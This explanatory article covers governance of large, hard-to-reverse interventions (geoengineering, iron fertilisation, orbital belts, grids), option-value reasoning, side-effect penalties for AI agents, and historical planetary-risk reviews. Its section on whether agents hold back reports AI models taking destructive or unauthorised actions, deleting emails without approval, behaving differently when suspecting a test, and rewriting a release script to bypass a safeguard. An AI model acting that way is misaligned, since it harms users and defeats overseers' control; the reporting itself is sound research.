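# Governing large, hard-to-reverse interventions by AI systems

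## Large interventions and the AI systems that could plan or run them

Governing large, hard-to-reverse interventions means deciding who must agree, and on what evidence, before someone changes a physical system that many people share, such as the climate, a region of the ocean, the space around the Earth, or a power grid. An intervention is an action meant to change the state of such a system. It is hard to reverse when restoring the earlier state would be very slow, very expensive, or impossible.

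Disputes over large interventions predate AI. In the early 1960s astronomers opposed an American plan to put a belt of copper wires into orbit, and climate scientists now face a similar dispute over proposals to cool the planet. In *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, Talati (2025) writes that by far the most challenging question in the field is who decides, how, and toward what outcome. Talati has served on the oversight committees of two solar geoengineering research programmes.

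An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, including tools that control physical equipment. Such agents can prepare studies of a power grid or adjust the heating of an office building, and the same methods could in principle be used for much larger plans.

### The interventions

Solar geoengineering covers proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back to space. *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), an assessment by the US National Academies, gives the rule of thumb that reflecting roughly 1% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs may be enough to cancel the warming from the carbon dioxide people have added since pre-industrial times. That carbon dioxide holds back about 2.3 watts per square metre, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts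 of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole surface and over day and night, so 1% is about 2.4 watts, slightly more than the carbon dioxide holds back.

Stratospheric aerosol injection would do this with reflective particles at roughly 20 km altitude. In the most-studied version, aircraft release sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into sulphate particles over about a month. The altitude matters because particles stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, while rain and cloud clear them from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Stratospheric winds spread the particles across a hemisphere within a few months. Few aircraft fly that high. According to *Stratospheric aerosol injection*, an explainer from SRM360, a media site devoted to the subject, the work would probably need specially designed aircraft. Existing heavy aircraft can reach the stratosphere only near the poles,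 where it begins at a lower altitude but particles fall out sooner.

For 1°C of cooling, the Royal Society gives a figure of around 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, or some 10 million tonnes of material a year. Heathrow airport has about 650 take-offs a day. The nearest natural precedent is the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere at once. The British briefing puts the resulting cooling at about 0.3°C and the American one at about 0.5°C. The eruption is an imperfect guide because its particles were gone within a few years, before the oceans had time to respond fully, whereas a programme that tops up the layer every day would keep cooling the planet.

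Nobody could know at the start how long such a programme would run. Its length would depend on how fast countries cut emissions and how sensitive the climate turns out to be, and the Royal Society gives a range of many decades to centuries. Global temperatures, however, could begin to fall within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of geoengineering.

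The effects would also differ by region. In climate models, injection at the equator alone reduces rainfall there, and injection in only one hemisphere can shift the tropical rains. Injection at about 30° north and south produces more even cooling. The choice of flight routes would therefore partly determine whose rainfall changes, though for some regions models differ even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease.

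Marine cloud brightening would use sprayers, probably on ships, to blow fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. Cloud droplets form around the salt grains, so the same amount of water ends up in more and smaller droplets, which have more total surface area and reflect more light. Ship exhaust already does this by accident, leaving bright streaks in marine cloud. The salt lasts for days at most, so spraying would have to be almost continuous. The Royal Society estimates that roughly 1°C of global cooling would take 27,000 sprayers, each running day and night at 100 litres a minute, or almost four million tonnes of water a day in total. Present sprayers fall far short of this, and in some conditions extra particles can make a cloud darker. One outdoor trial has shown that salt sprayed from the sea surface changes the particle count at cloud base, but as of October 2025 no trial had shown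 brighter clouds. A regional use, such as shading a coral reef, would need far less equipment, though the air would carry some of the cooling elsewhere.

Ocean iron fertilisation aims to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Across large parts of the ocean, the surface water has plenty of nitrate and phosphate but too little iron, which limits the growth of drifting algae called phytoplankton. When a ship adds dissolved iron, the algae bloom and take up carbon, and some of that carbon sinks. It has to reach a depth of about 500 to 1,000 metres to stay out of the atmosphere for a century or more. *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials* (Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of the share that gets that deep range from 10% to 50% or more.

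Between 1993 and 2009 scientists ran 13 major trials. In each, they added the equivalent of 350 to 4,000 kg of iron to patches of up to 300 square kilometres and monitored the result for 10 to 40 days. The trials established that iron makes the algae grow. They provide much less evidence about whether the carbon stays down, because most ended too early and only one had adequate instruments at depth. Buesseler and colleagues want the next trials to cover more than 1,000 square kilometres and last at least three to six months, long enough to watch the bloom decay and the water return to its earlier state. They advocate this research but acknowledge that the method may cost less than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide removed, so the barrier to using it is low, "with or without good science". In September 2026 an international coalition adopted shared principles for such research, according to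 the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026).

The copper wires of the 1960s were part of Project West Ford, a communications experiment. According to *Project West Ford* (Physics Today, 1964), the project released more than 400 million of them, each less than an inch long, into a polar orbit about 2,000 miles up in May 1963. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which ran the experiment, gives the figures as 480 million wires and 2,200 miles. Over several weeks the wires spread into a belt that reflected radio signals between ground stations. Astronomers feared that the belt would interfere with their observations, and others feared collisions with satellites. The designers therefore gave the wires a large surface area for their mass, so that the pressure of sunlight would shorten their time in orbit. A board of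 the National Academy of Sciences later found no interference with optical or radio astronomy. Some wires went up stuck together, and decades later Wiedemann, Bendisch and colleagues were still modelling those clumps as a small part of the debris around the Earth.

How long material stays in orbit depends mostly on height. A few hundred kilometres up, thin air drags most objects down within years, but above about 1,000 km they can remain for centuries. Today the risk comes more from dead satellites left in orbit than from deliberate belts of material. These satellites can break up into clouds of fragments that linger for many years, according to UN-SPIDER's summary of the European Space Agency's findings, *ESA Space Environment Report 2025* (2025).

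Power and water networks differ from the other cases in that people intervene in them all the time. A grid operator has to match supply to demand second by second, by calling on power stations, switching lines and, in an emergency, cutting customers off. A single switching action may last minutes, but the overall operation continues for as long as the grid does. The interconnected grid of continental Europe serves some 400 million people. Water systems are slower and smaller, usually covering a city or a region. Water can take hours or days to travel from the treatment works to the tap, so wrongly dosed water keeps moving through the pipes after the operator has corrected the dose at the source.

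### Adviser, operator, initiator

An AI agent could take part in any of these interventions as an adviser, an operator or an initiator. An adviser designs the plan and leaves people to carry it out. In an aerosol programme, it would work out how much aerosol to release and at which latitudes. An operator runs equipment within a plan that people have set, and would adjust the release rate on each flight as measurements came in. An initiator chooses the intervention and starts it, and would decide that the cooling should begin and arrange for the aircraft. The same software could fill any of these roles, depending on which decisions people have handed over to it.

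One documented example of an AI adviser comes from electricity. The companies that run high-voltage grids constantly carry out studies, which are simulations of how the network would behave under given conditions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes software that connects AI agents to a power-system simulator. The aim is for an engineer to make a request in ordinary language and for the agent to turn it into simulator commands, run them and summarise the results. The agent does not control the grid itself. The software is an early testbed, and the paper lists human oversight and a traceable record among the requirements for industrial use.

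The example of an operator is more ordinary. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) reports that reinforcement-learning agents, programs that improve by trial and reward, adjust heating and the timing of energy use in commercial buildings. The agents control when the heating runs, but people still decide what the building is for and how warm it should be.

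There is no comparable well-known example of an initiator, an AI agent that chose and started a physical intervention at the scale of a grid, a stretch of ocean or the atmosphere. A case could have occurred without entering the public record.

### AI in physical systems in 2026

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as artificial systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world" through continuous feedback. Applications range from robotics and manufacturing to infrastructure and scientific experiments, and some are much further developed than others.

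Several such systems are in routine use. Ghoroghi describes AI building control as arriving "vendor by vendor, one building at a time". Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some American and Chinese cities. Drones have delivered medical supplies in Rwanda since 2016 without a pilot steering them. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned forecasting model alongside its physics-based one. The model's forecasts inform consequential decisions, but it takes no action itself.

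Climate modelling is further behind for solar geoengineering, where the evidence still comes mainly from physics-based models. Records of past weather include few years with high levels of sulphate in the stratosphere, and no period in which people maintained such a layer for decades. This limits what a planner could learn from a model trained only on those records.

Power engineers have used narrow AI for forecasting, optimisation and control for years, but grid agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly at the research stage. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from the narrower models toward agents that interpret a request, look up knowledge about the grid, call outside software and coordinate several steps. It also warns that connecting such agents to critical functions brings new kinds of failure. In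 a research system called Grid-Agent, one agent plans fixes when the network breaches its operating limits, and a second tests them in an isolated environment. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), which describes Grid-Agent, says power systems need a rule that chatbots lack: trusted engineering software should produce the numbers, and a separate check should compare them with physical and operating limits before they reach the human operator.

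Research on households suggests the same. The title of one November study, *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026), is also its conclusion. Researchers are still studying language-model tools that advise on energy retrofits for buildings.

Autonomous laboratories fall somewhere between research and service. Software picks the next experiment, robots carry it out, and the result informs the next choice. These laboratories do real scientific work, but inside a room and with materials that people have put there. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) gives the more ambitious example of a drone that predicts how a wildfire will spread and coordinates the effort to put it out, which would mean operating across a whole landscape. The article is about how to design networks of such machines, and it is better read as a forecast than as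 a report on equipment already in use.

### How an AI operator differs from a project team

The clearest difference is speed. In the iron trials, the scientists on board the ship added iron one to four times per experiment and could discuss each addition beforehand. Software that controls a building or a grid device can act every few minutes or every few seconds for months.

Unlike a human team, an AI agent can also be copied at little cost, so an operator can run copies in a thousand buildings at once, all with the same training and the same weaknesses. Ghoroghi describes the reverse case, in which agents from different vendors share one building, work for different owners and tenants, and pursue partly conflicting interests.

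A project team normally writes down its plan, and the document stays unchanged long enough for somebody else to read it, whereas an AI agent can revise its plan after every new measurement. The agent itself also changes. Morabito and Tatipamula point out that developers update models, prompts and tools within days or weeks, while the robots, vehicles and industrial equipment that depend on them may stay in service for decades. A machine may therefore run on a different model within months of being inspected.

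Finally, an agent can have physical effects without owning any machinery. Software agents already trade on markets and negotiate with customers, and one with an email account and a budget can hire firms and order goods. Human teams use contractors too, but they usually send someone to the site. To put material in the stratosphere, an agent would need a chemical supplier, an aircraft charter and a means of payment, and each firm might see only its own order.

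## What makes an action hard to reverse, and when waiting is worth it

In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way, and sets out two more useful meanings. In the first, an irreversible step closes off choices that somebody may want later. In the second, the loss is different in kind, even unique, so no replacement makes up for it. The death of the last breeding pair of a species is irreversible in both senses, while a warehouse fire is barely irreversible in either, since the owner can rebuild.

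### Physical, economic and political irreversibility

An action is physically irreversible when no physical process can undo it, or only a very slow one can. It is economically irreversible when the money already spent can't be put to another use, or when reversing the action would cost more than anyone will pay. It is politically irreversible when reversing it is possible and affordable, but the people who could do so have reasons not to. Each kind is a matter of degree. The natural measure is time for the physical kind and money for the economic kind. For the political kind, it is roughly how many parties would have to agree and how long that would take.

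Extinction is the extreme case of a physical change that is hard to reverse. A shrinking population can recover, sometimes within a few generations, as long as animals able to breed remain. Once they are gone, no amount of time or money will bring the species back.

A dam is harder to classify. Between 2011 and 2014, the US government removed two dams from the Elwha River in Washington State, about a century after the first was built. The restoration project cost about $325 million. Congress had passed the law for it in 1992, so the politics and planning took far longer than the demolition. The river runs freely again, but the salmon runs lost while it was dammed can't be replaced. The term in US environmental law for what a builder gives up in such cases is "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources.

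Aerosol from a single stratospheric release falls out in about a year, so the release is physically one of the more reversible ways to alter the climate. Its consequences may last longer, though. If it shifts rainfall and a region loses a harvest, the aerosol's disappearance won't restore that harvest.

Now suppose the releases continue for twenty years, with purpose-built aircraft. The particles still fall out in about a year, but the aircraft are good for little else, and their makers, their crews and the governments of regions that gained rainfall all have reasons to lobby for the flights to continue. Stopping suddenly may also have become dangerous, which is a separate problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives fishing fleets as the standard example of single-use investment in a chapter on cost-benefit analysis. Owners of fishing boats also have an interest in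 opposing smaller catches, so economic irreversibility tends to lead to political irreversibility.

Software engineers have had to define reversibility for AI agents too. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever acted must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. These requirements were written for files and databases, but they suit physical systems surprisingly well. A dam fails all three, because nobody recorded the whole valley, removing the dam requires a legislature's approval, and farms and towns have adapted to the reservoir.

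Waghmare and Sufi grade software tools on a five-step scale, from calls that change nothing up to disclosures, which no backup can undo. Grading is contentious even for software tools. When one of them reviewed 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals, only 75 matched the draft ratings and 67 were higher. Many of the differences depended on whether outsiders might have seen the result and who could repair it.

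### The option-value argument

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, gave the standard economic argument for waiting. Picture the owner of a tract of wild land who must decide how much of it to develop now and how much later. The argument has four premises:

1. The owner can decide again later.
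2. Development is permanent and preservation is not. Whoever leaves the land wild today can still build tomorrow.
3. Nobody knows yet how much people will value the land in the future, either wild or developed.
4. Some of that knowledge will arrive before the later decision, whether or not anyone builds in the meantime.

Preservation therefore has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out, because only an owner who has not yet built can respond to new information. Economists call this quasi-option value. The argument holds even if the owner is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

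For example, suppose that acting now yields 10 today and then, with equal chance, either +40 or −50. The expected value is 10 + 20 − 25 = 5, so acting now passes a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting forgoes the 10, but the decision-maker then learns which case is the real one and acts only in the good one. The expected value of waiting is therefore half of 40, or 20, which is 15 more than that of acting now. Acting now is better only if delay causes losses of more than 15 beyond the forgone 10.

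All of that 20 comes from the information. Someone who waited and learned nothing would face an equal chance of +40 or −50, worth −5 on average, and would stay out. If V is the later payoff, the average of max(V, 0) can never be less than max(average of V, 0). The quasi-option value is the difference between the two, here 20 − 0 = 20. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment, whose "option value" is the whole gain from being free to wait, here 15. The similar terms have caused some confusion, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two ideas relate.

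The result is sensitive to the premises, and changing them one at a time shows how much each matters.

The case for waiting depends partly on the action being permanent. If a decision-maker who acts and then gets bad news can undo the action at a loss of C instead of suffering the −50, acting now is worth 10 + 20 − C/2, which beats waiting whenever C is below 20. So starting early can make sense even when reversal involves some loss, provided the loss is small enough and the decision-maker is willing to reverse the action. When a programme has a lobby, C may be very high in practice even if it is low on paper.

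The answer may also come too late. If the chance of learning it in time is only one in four, waiting is worth 5, the same as acting now.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge for large interventions. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls it "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes it. Sometimes the information comes only from acting. For example, we can't learn how much carbon sinks after iron fertilisation without fertilising some of the ocean. Waiting alone is then worth nothing, and the useful alternative is a small, reversible trial. If such a trial settled the question, it would be worth up to 15. For both the ocean and the atmosphere, it is hard to know whether a trial can be small enough to reverse and still large enough to settle anything.

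### When inaction is irreversible too

The main objection to waiting is that it can also cause permanent losses. While governments wait to learn more about cooling the planet, ice melts and species die out. The OECD makes the general point that both the benefits a project destroys and the money a policy costs may be unrecoverable. Charles Kolstad and Pindyck modelled the timing of climate policy and found that irreversibility gives reasons both to act early and to wait. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which favours cutting emissions early, but a power company cannot recover money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, which favours waiting.

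The objection adds the damage from delay to the calculation without changing the method. If delay does 20 of damage, waiting is worth 0 and acting now is worth 5, so acting now is right. The dispute is therefore about whether delay does more or less than 15 of damage, which has to be settled case by case. A grid operator who has just lost a large power station may face blackouts within seconds, and an automatic system that paused to consult a committee would do harm. But the damage from delaying an aerosol programme builds up over years, so a month spent asking more people adds little to it.

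*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns the option argument into a rule for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In the example, waiting means giving up today's benefit, and it remains the better choice until that benefit rises from 10 to 25.

Sunstein adds a separate rule for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. Changing the bad outcome in the example from −50 to −5,000 suggests why one rule may not be enough. Waiting for perfect information is still worth 20, because the decision-maker never acts in the bad case. But suppose the test wrongly gives the all-clear in 1% of bad cases. Those errors reduce the expected value by 25, so waiting and then acting on good news is worth −5. With stakes that high, an all-clear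 from a test that catches 99% of bad cases does not justify going ahead.

### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and statutes handle irreversible harm through the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls this sensible because regulators often have to act before the evidence is conclusive. Sunstein (2003) describes a more demanding version, which calls for caution until something is shown to be safe and doesn't require unambiguous evidence of harm. The strongest form puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the action.

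In the worked example, the strong form forbids acting now because nobody can rule out the −50. The option-value argument gives the same answer, but the strong form would still forbid acting if the loss from delay were 30, or even 300. Applied consistently, it would also forbid delay, since nobody has shown that waiting is safe, and this is the paralysis that Sunstein's title refers to.

The weak form of the precautionary principle does not settle the example. It rules out the argument that regulators must do nothing until the odds are certain, but leaves open how to weigh the costs. It is also a poor guide to interventions proposed as remedies, because both sides can invoke it. With solar geoengineering, supporters can present aerosol injection as a cost-effective measure against irreversible warming, and opponents can present it as the threat. The option-value argument does better because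 it requires both sides to state what they expect to learn, by when, and what happens in the meantime.

### Two attempts to compute irreversibility for AI agents

Before chatbots could use tools, some AI researchers tried to build caution about irreversible effects into an agent's objective. They worked with reinforcement learning, where a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a door may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in the way. The researchers wanted a general penalty that would protect the vase even if no one had specified it.

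Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It measures how much harder the agent's action makes it to reach other states of the world, compared with doing nothing. A state that the agent could reach in N steps scores γ to the power N, where γ is a number just below 1. With γ at 0.9, a state ten steps away scores about 0.35, and an unreachable state scores 0. Setting γ to exactly 1 makes the score the probability of ever reaching the state, so the agent is penalized only for permanent loss and not for slow recovery.

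Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different route in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their penalty asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. In its usual form the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and a₀ is the baseline action, usually doing nothing. Qᵢ measures the best the agent could do at auxiliary goal i from then on. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

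Both groups tested their ideas on gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the exit. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

In an invented example, the short route earns 1.0 and the long one 0.9. The two auxiliary goals, putting the box on a certain square and standing on another, are worth 0.8 and 0.6 if the agent does nothing. Cornering the box cuts the first to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, for a penalty of 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 0.57. The long route lowers each by 0.1, for a penalty of 0.2 ÷ 1.4, or 0.14. With λ at 1, the short route scores 0.43 and the long one 0.76, so the agent takes the long route. With λ below about 0.23, it pushes the box into the corner.

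Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents were careful and effective even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated.

The known failures mostly concern the baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps a diner from taking sushi off a conveyor belt. If the agent compares the world with one where it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back to smash as it otherwise would have. Comparing each step with doing nothing removes that incentive, but it can miss delayed effects unless the agent simulates the future from each step. Delayed effects are the worry with an ocean or a climate. Stuart Armstrong described another loophole, in which the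 agent builds a second machine to do the work while its own abilities stay close to the baseline.

Both penalties also require computing what remains reachable or achievable after each action, which is easy on a small grid, but nobody knows how to do it for the atmosphere. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this work, allows other scores in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is useful for a system that makes thousands of small decisions, but much less useful for a decision made only once.

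### Whether current agents hold back

Today's agents run on large language models, whose caution comes more from training and instructions than from an explicit penalty. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models from 2026 and earlier refrain from acting when they should. The test uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single detail, such as contradictory instructions or a failed tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. A model gets credit only for handling both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

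The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were not significantly more likely to decline tasks that would change something (63%) than tasks that only required a report (62%). Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

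When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, the agent had already received it in a tool's output and carried on in 74% of the failed runs, so ignorance does not explain most of these failures. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented those actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Better detection of irreversible actions would only partly help with agents like these.

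Newer models do better at avoiding hard-to-reverse actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published alongside the model, reports tests in realistic office software, where instructions were ambiguous and files were confusingly similar but there was always one safe way to finish. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra took none. Unauthorised transactions, which can be just as hard to take back, fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. When the older model was given written rules on when to stop and ask for approval, it also took no destructive actions, and its unauthorised transactions fell to 7.4%.

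These low rates are harder to interpret because Astra may have suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested Astra before release, found that the model's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that its own low counts of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, where such awareness was much rarer. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, compared with 73 by the older model. In one case, a safeguard blocked the release of unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception.

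Anthropic's tests had similar results. To evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that step, and had models choose the next action. The models repeated the destructive step less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. It also reports rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, where the model worked around safety checks.

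An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The inbox was large, and the rule apparently fell out of the agent's working memory, so the agent began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The article also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of runs.

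Since restraint is unreliable, some engineers make the actions themselves easier to undo. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it and gives the agent snapshots to return to. Agents corrected their own mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. However, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a whole file to its earlier state erased whatever a colleague had written since. Both remedies also need a copy of the earlier state, which is easy to keep for a folder of files. A river or a live power grid can't be copied this way, so the closest substitute is to try the action in a simulation first.

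## Safety reviews of experiments feared to endanger the whole planet

When a single attempt could do the damage, people have to judge the danger mostly by calculation. Physicists have faced this problem several times since 1942. The fear was that the first atomic bomb and the large particle colliders could end life on Earth, and that copper needles and a nuclear explosion in orbit could do lasting damage to the space around the planet. All four experiments went ahead, so these cases show how experts came to approve them but include no final refusal.

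### Igniting the atmosphere

The first fear was that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised it in 1942, in a group of about eight physicists discussing bomb design at Berkeley. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy that heated the air around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. They concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite.

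Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did a first calculation and found ignition extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski then worked through the problem in more detail. The best-known account of the argument, report LA-602, dates from 1946, the year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Konopinski wrote it with Cloyd Marvin and with Teller, who had raised the fear.

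The burning could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained more energy from fusion than it lost. A pair of nitrogen nuclei releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts when it fuses. The region loses energy because electrons pick it up from the hot nuclei and give it off as X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately assumed a very high rate, based on the full size of the nuclei. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could have reached the hottest part of the range. Even then, the electrons would have lost further energy in collisions with light, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

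Bethe later wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The 1946 report was less certain. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) that the report allowed for a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning. It also called for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

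The story is best known for a number that probably didn't come from a calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in LA-602 that could yield such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier said that Buck misunderstood Compton. But Compton apparently never corrected the article, and Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk.

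Compton was Oppenheimer's superior in 1942 and could have objected. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. By July 1945 the decision lay with General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, and his superiors. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes how Groves kept the test on 16 July for that reason, and how the physicist Enrico Fermi took joking bets hours beforehand on whether it would destroy the world.

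Members of a secret project raised the fear, checked it and dismissed it among themselves. Measurements made years after the test confirmed that it had been safe. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing reaction rates, and fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke note that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

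### Copper needles in orbit

Project West Ford was a plan to put a belt of copper needles around the Earth. Its proponents at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory sought a review themselves, approaching Lloyd Berkner, chairman of the Space Science Board at the US National Academy of Sciences, in September 1959. *Setting Fire to the Last Forest* (Barentine, 2025) describes a less orderly later history than the board's published findings suggest.

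Berkner had the board appoint a committee under Oswald Villard, an electrical engineer at Stanford. In April 1960 the committee told the board in confidence that it was "deeply disturbed" by the project and recommended that the Air Force end it. Berkner then pressed individual members to drop their opposition. He believed that the military would launch regardless of what the astronomers said, and that the astronomers would have more influence if they cooperated. In June the committee reversed its recommendation. The board announced that the first test would probably harm no branch of science, but that a permanent system might.

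Most astronomers feared later belts more than the test itself. A single belt made from 75 pounds of copper would be hard even to detect, but if it succeeded, both superpowers might be tempted to put up denser ones. Some astronomers therefore wanted to oppose the first experiment even if it was harmless, but the majority, who prevailed, preferred to let it go ahead and measure the effects. Independent checking was also incomplete because details of the orbit and the dispenser were secret. William Liller of Harvard, who estimated the effect on optical telescopes, therefore had to accept the laboratory's figures for the density and spread of the needles.

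Astronomers abroad had less say and objected more strongly. The French and Belgian academies of science issued statements of concern. In August 1961 Britain's Royal Astronomical Society wrote to Kennedy's science adviser that it found such a step inconceivable without the fullest consultation. Later that month the International Astronomical Union, meeting in Berkeley, declared that any significant change to the Earth's environment required international study and agreement first, and that no group was entitled to make one by itself. It asked governments not to launch until they had established beyond doubt that doing so would not damage astronomy.

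The US government did not accept that condition, but it had already set some of its own. The policy that President Kennedy approved in August 1961, reprinted in the Defense Science Board's *West Ford Communication Techniques* (1965), described a single experiment with a short-lived belt. The government would plan no further launches until scientists, including foreign ones, had evaluated the results. Any later belt would also depend on safeguards against harmful interference. The policy also called for giving astronomers everywhere information in time to observe the needles, and for publishing the data promptly.

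A change of plan had already threatened the limit on the belt's lifetime. The designers had chosen an orbit at about 3,600 km so that sunlight would bring the needles down within about seven years. Before the first planned launch, in the spring of 1961, the Air Force changed its requirements for the rocket, which could then no longer reach that altitude. In the alternative orbit, the needles might have stayed up for more than 20 years. A standing committee of astronomers, set up by the Space Science Board and led by John Findlay, urged a delay, and the Air Force waited. This is the clearest example among the four cases of reviewers changing what a proponent did.

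The first launch, in October 1961, failed when the dispenser did not spin up and the needles stayed in clumps. In March 1962 American diplomats told a United Nations committee that they had consulted foreign scientists extensively, but that the United States did not have to consult other countries or get their approval before acting in space. That May, the astronomical union's West Ford committee dropped its opposition and offered to help with the measurements.

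The second launch, in May 1963, partly worked. Between 15% and 40% of the needles separated, and engineers sent messages through the belt. On 18 May, before the needles had fully spread out, the belt was about 1.6% as bright as the night sky behind it, and it soon faded further. Findlay's committee, which made the Academy's finding of no interference, limited that finding to the observing techniques then in use, Physics Today reported at the time. The committee added that the predictions had been reasonably accurate. Most of the needles that had separated fell back to Earth around the beginning of 1966, close to the predicted date.

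That result did not show that a full system would be safe. The astronomers Allan Sandage and Charles Kowal, who had found the test belt harmless in their own observations, calculated that a belt with 100 times as much copper would at first be four times brighter than the natural night sky. No such belt followed, because in 1965 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon that ordinary relay satellites would do the job better for the same money. The Board treated the possible harm to science as irrelevant to that finding, although, according to an appendix, an economical permanent belt would almost certainly be a serious hazard.

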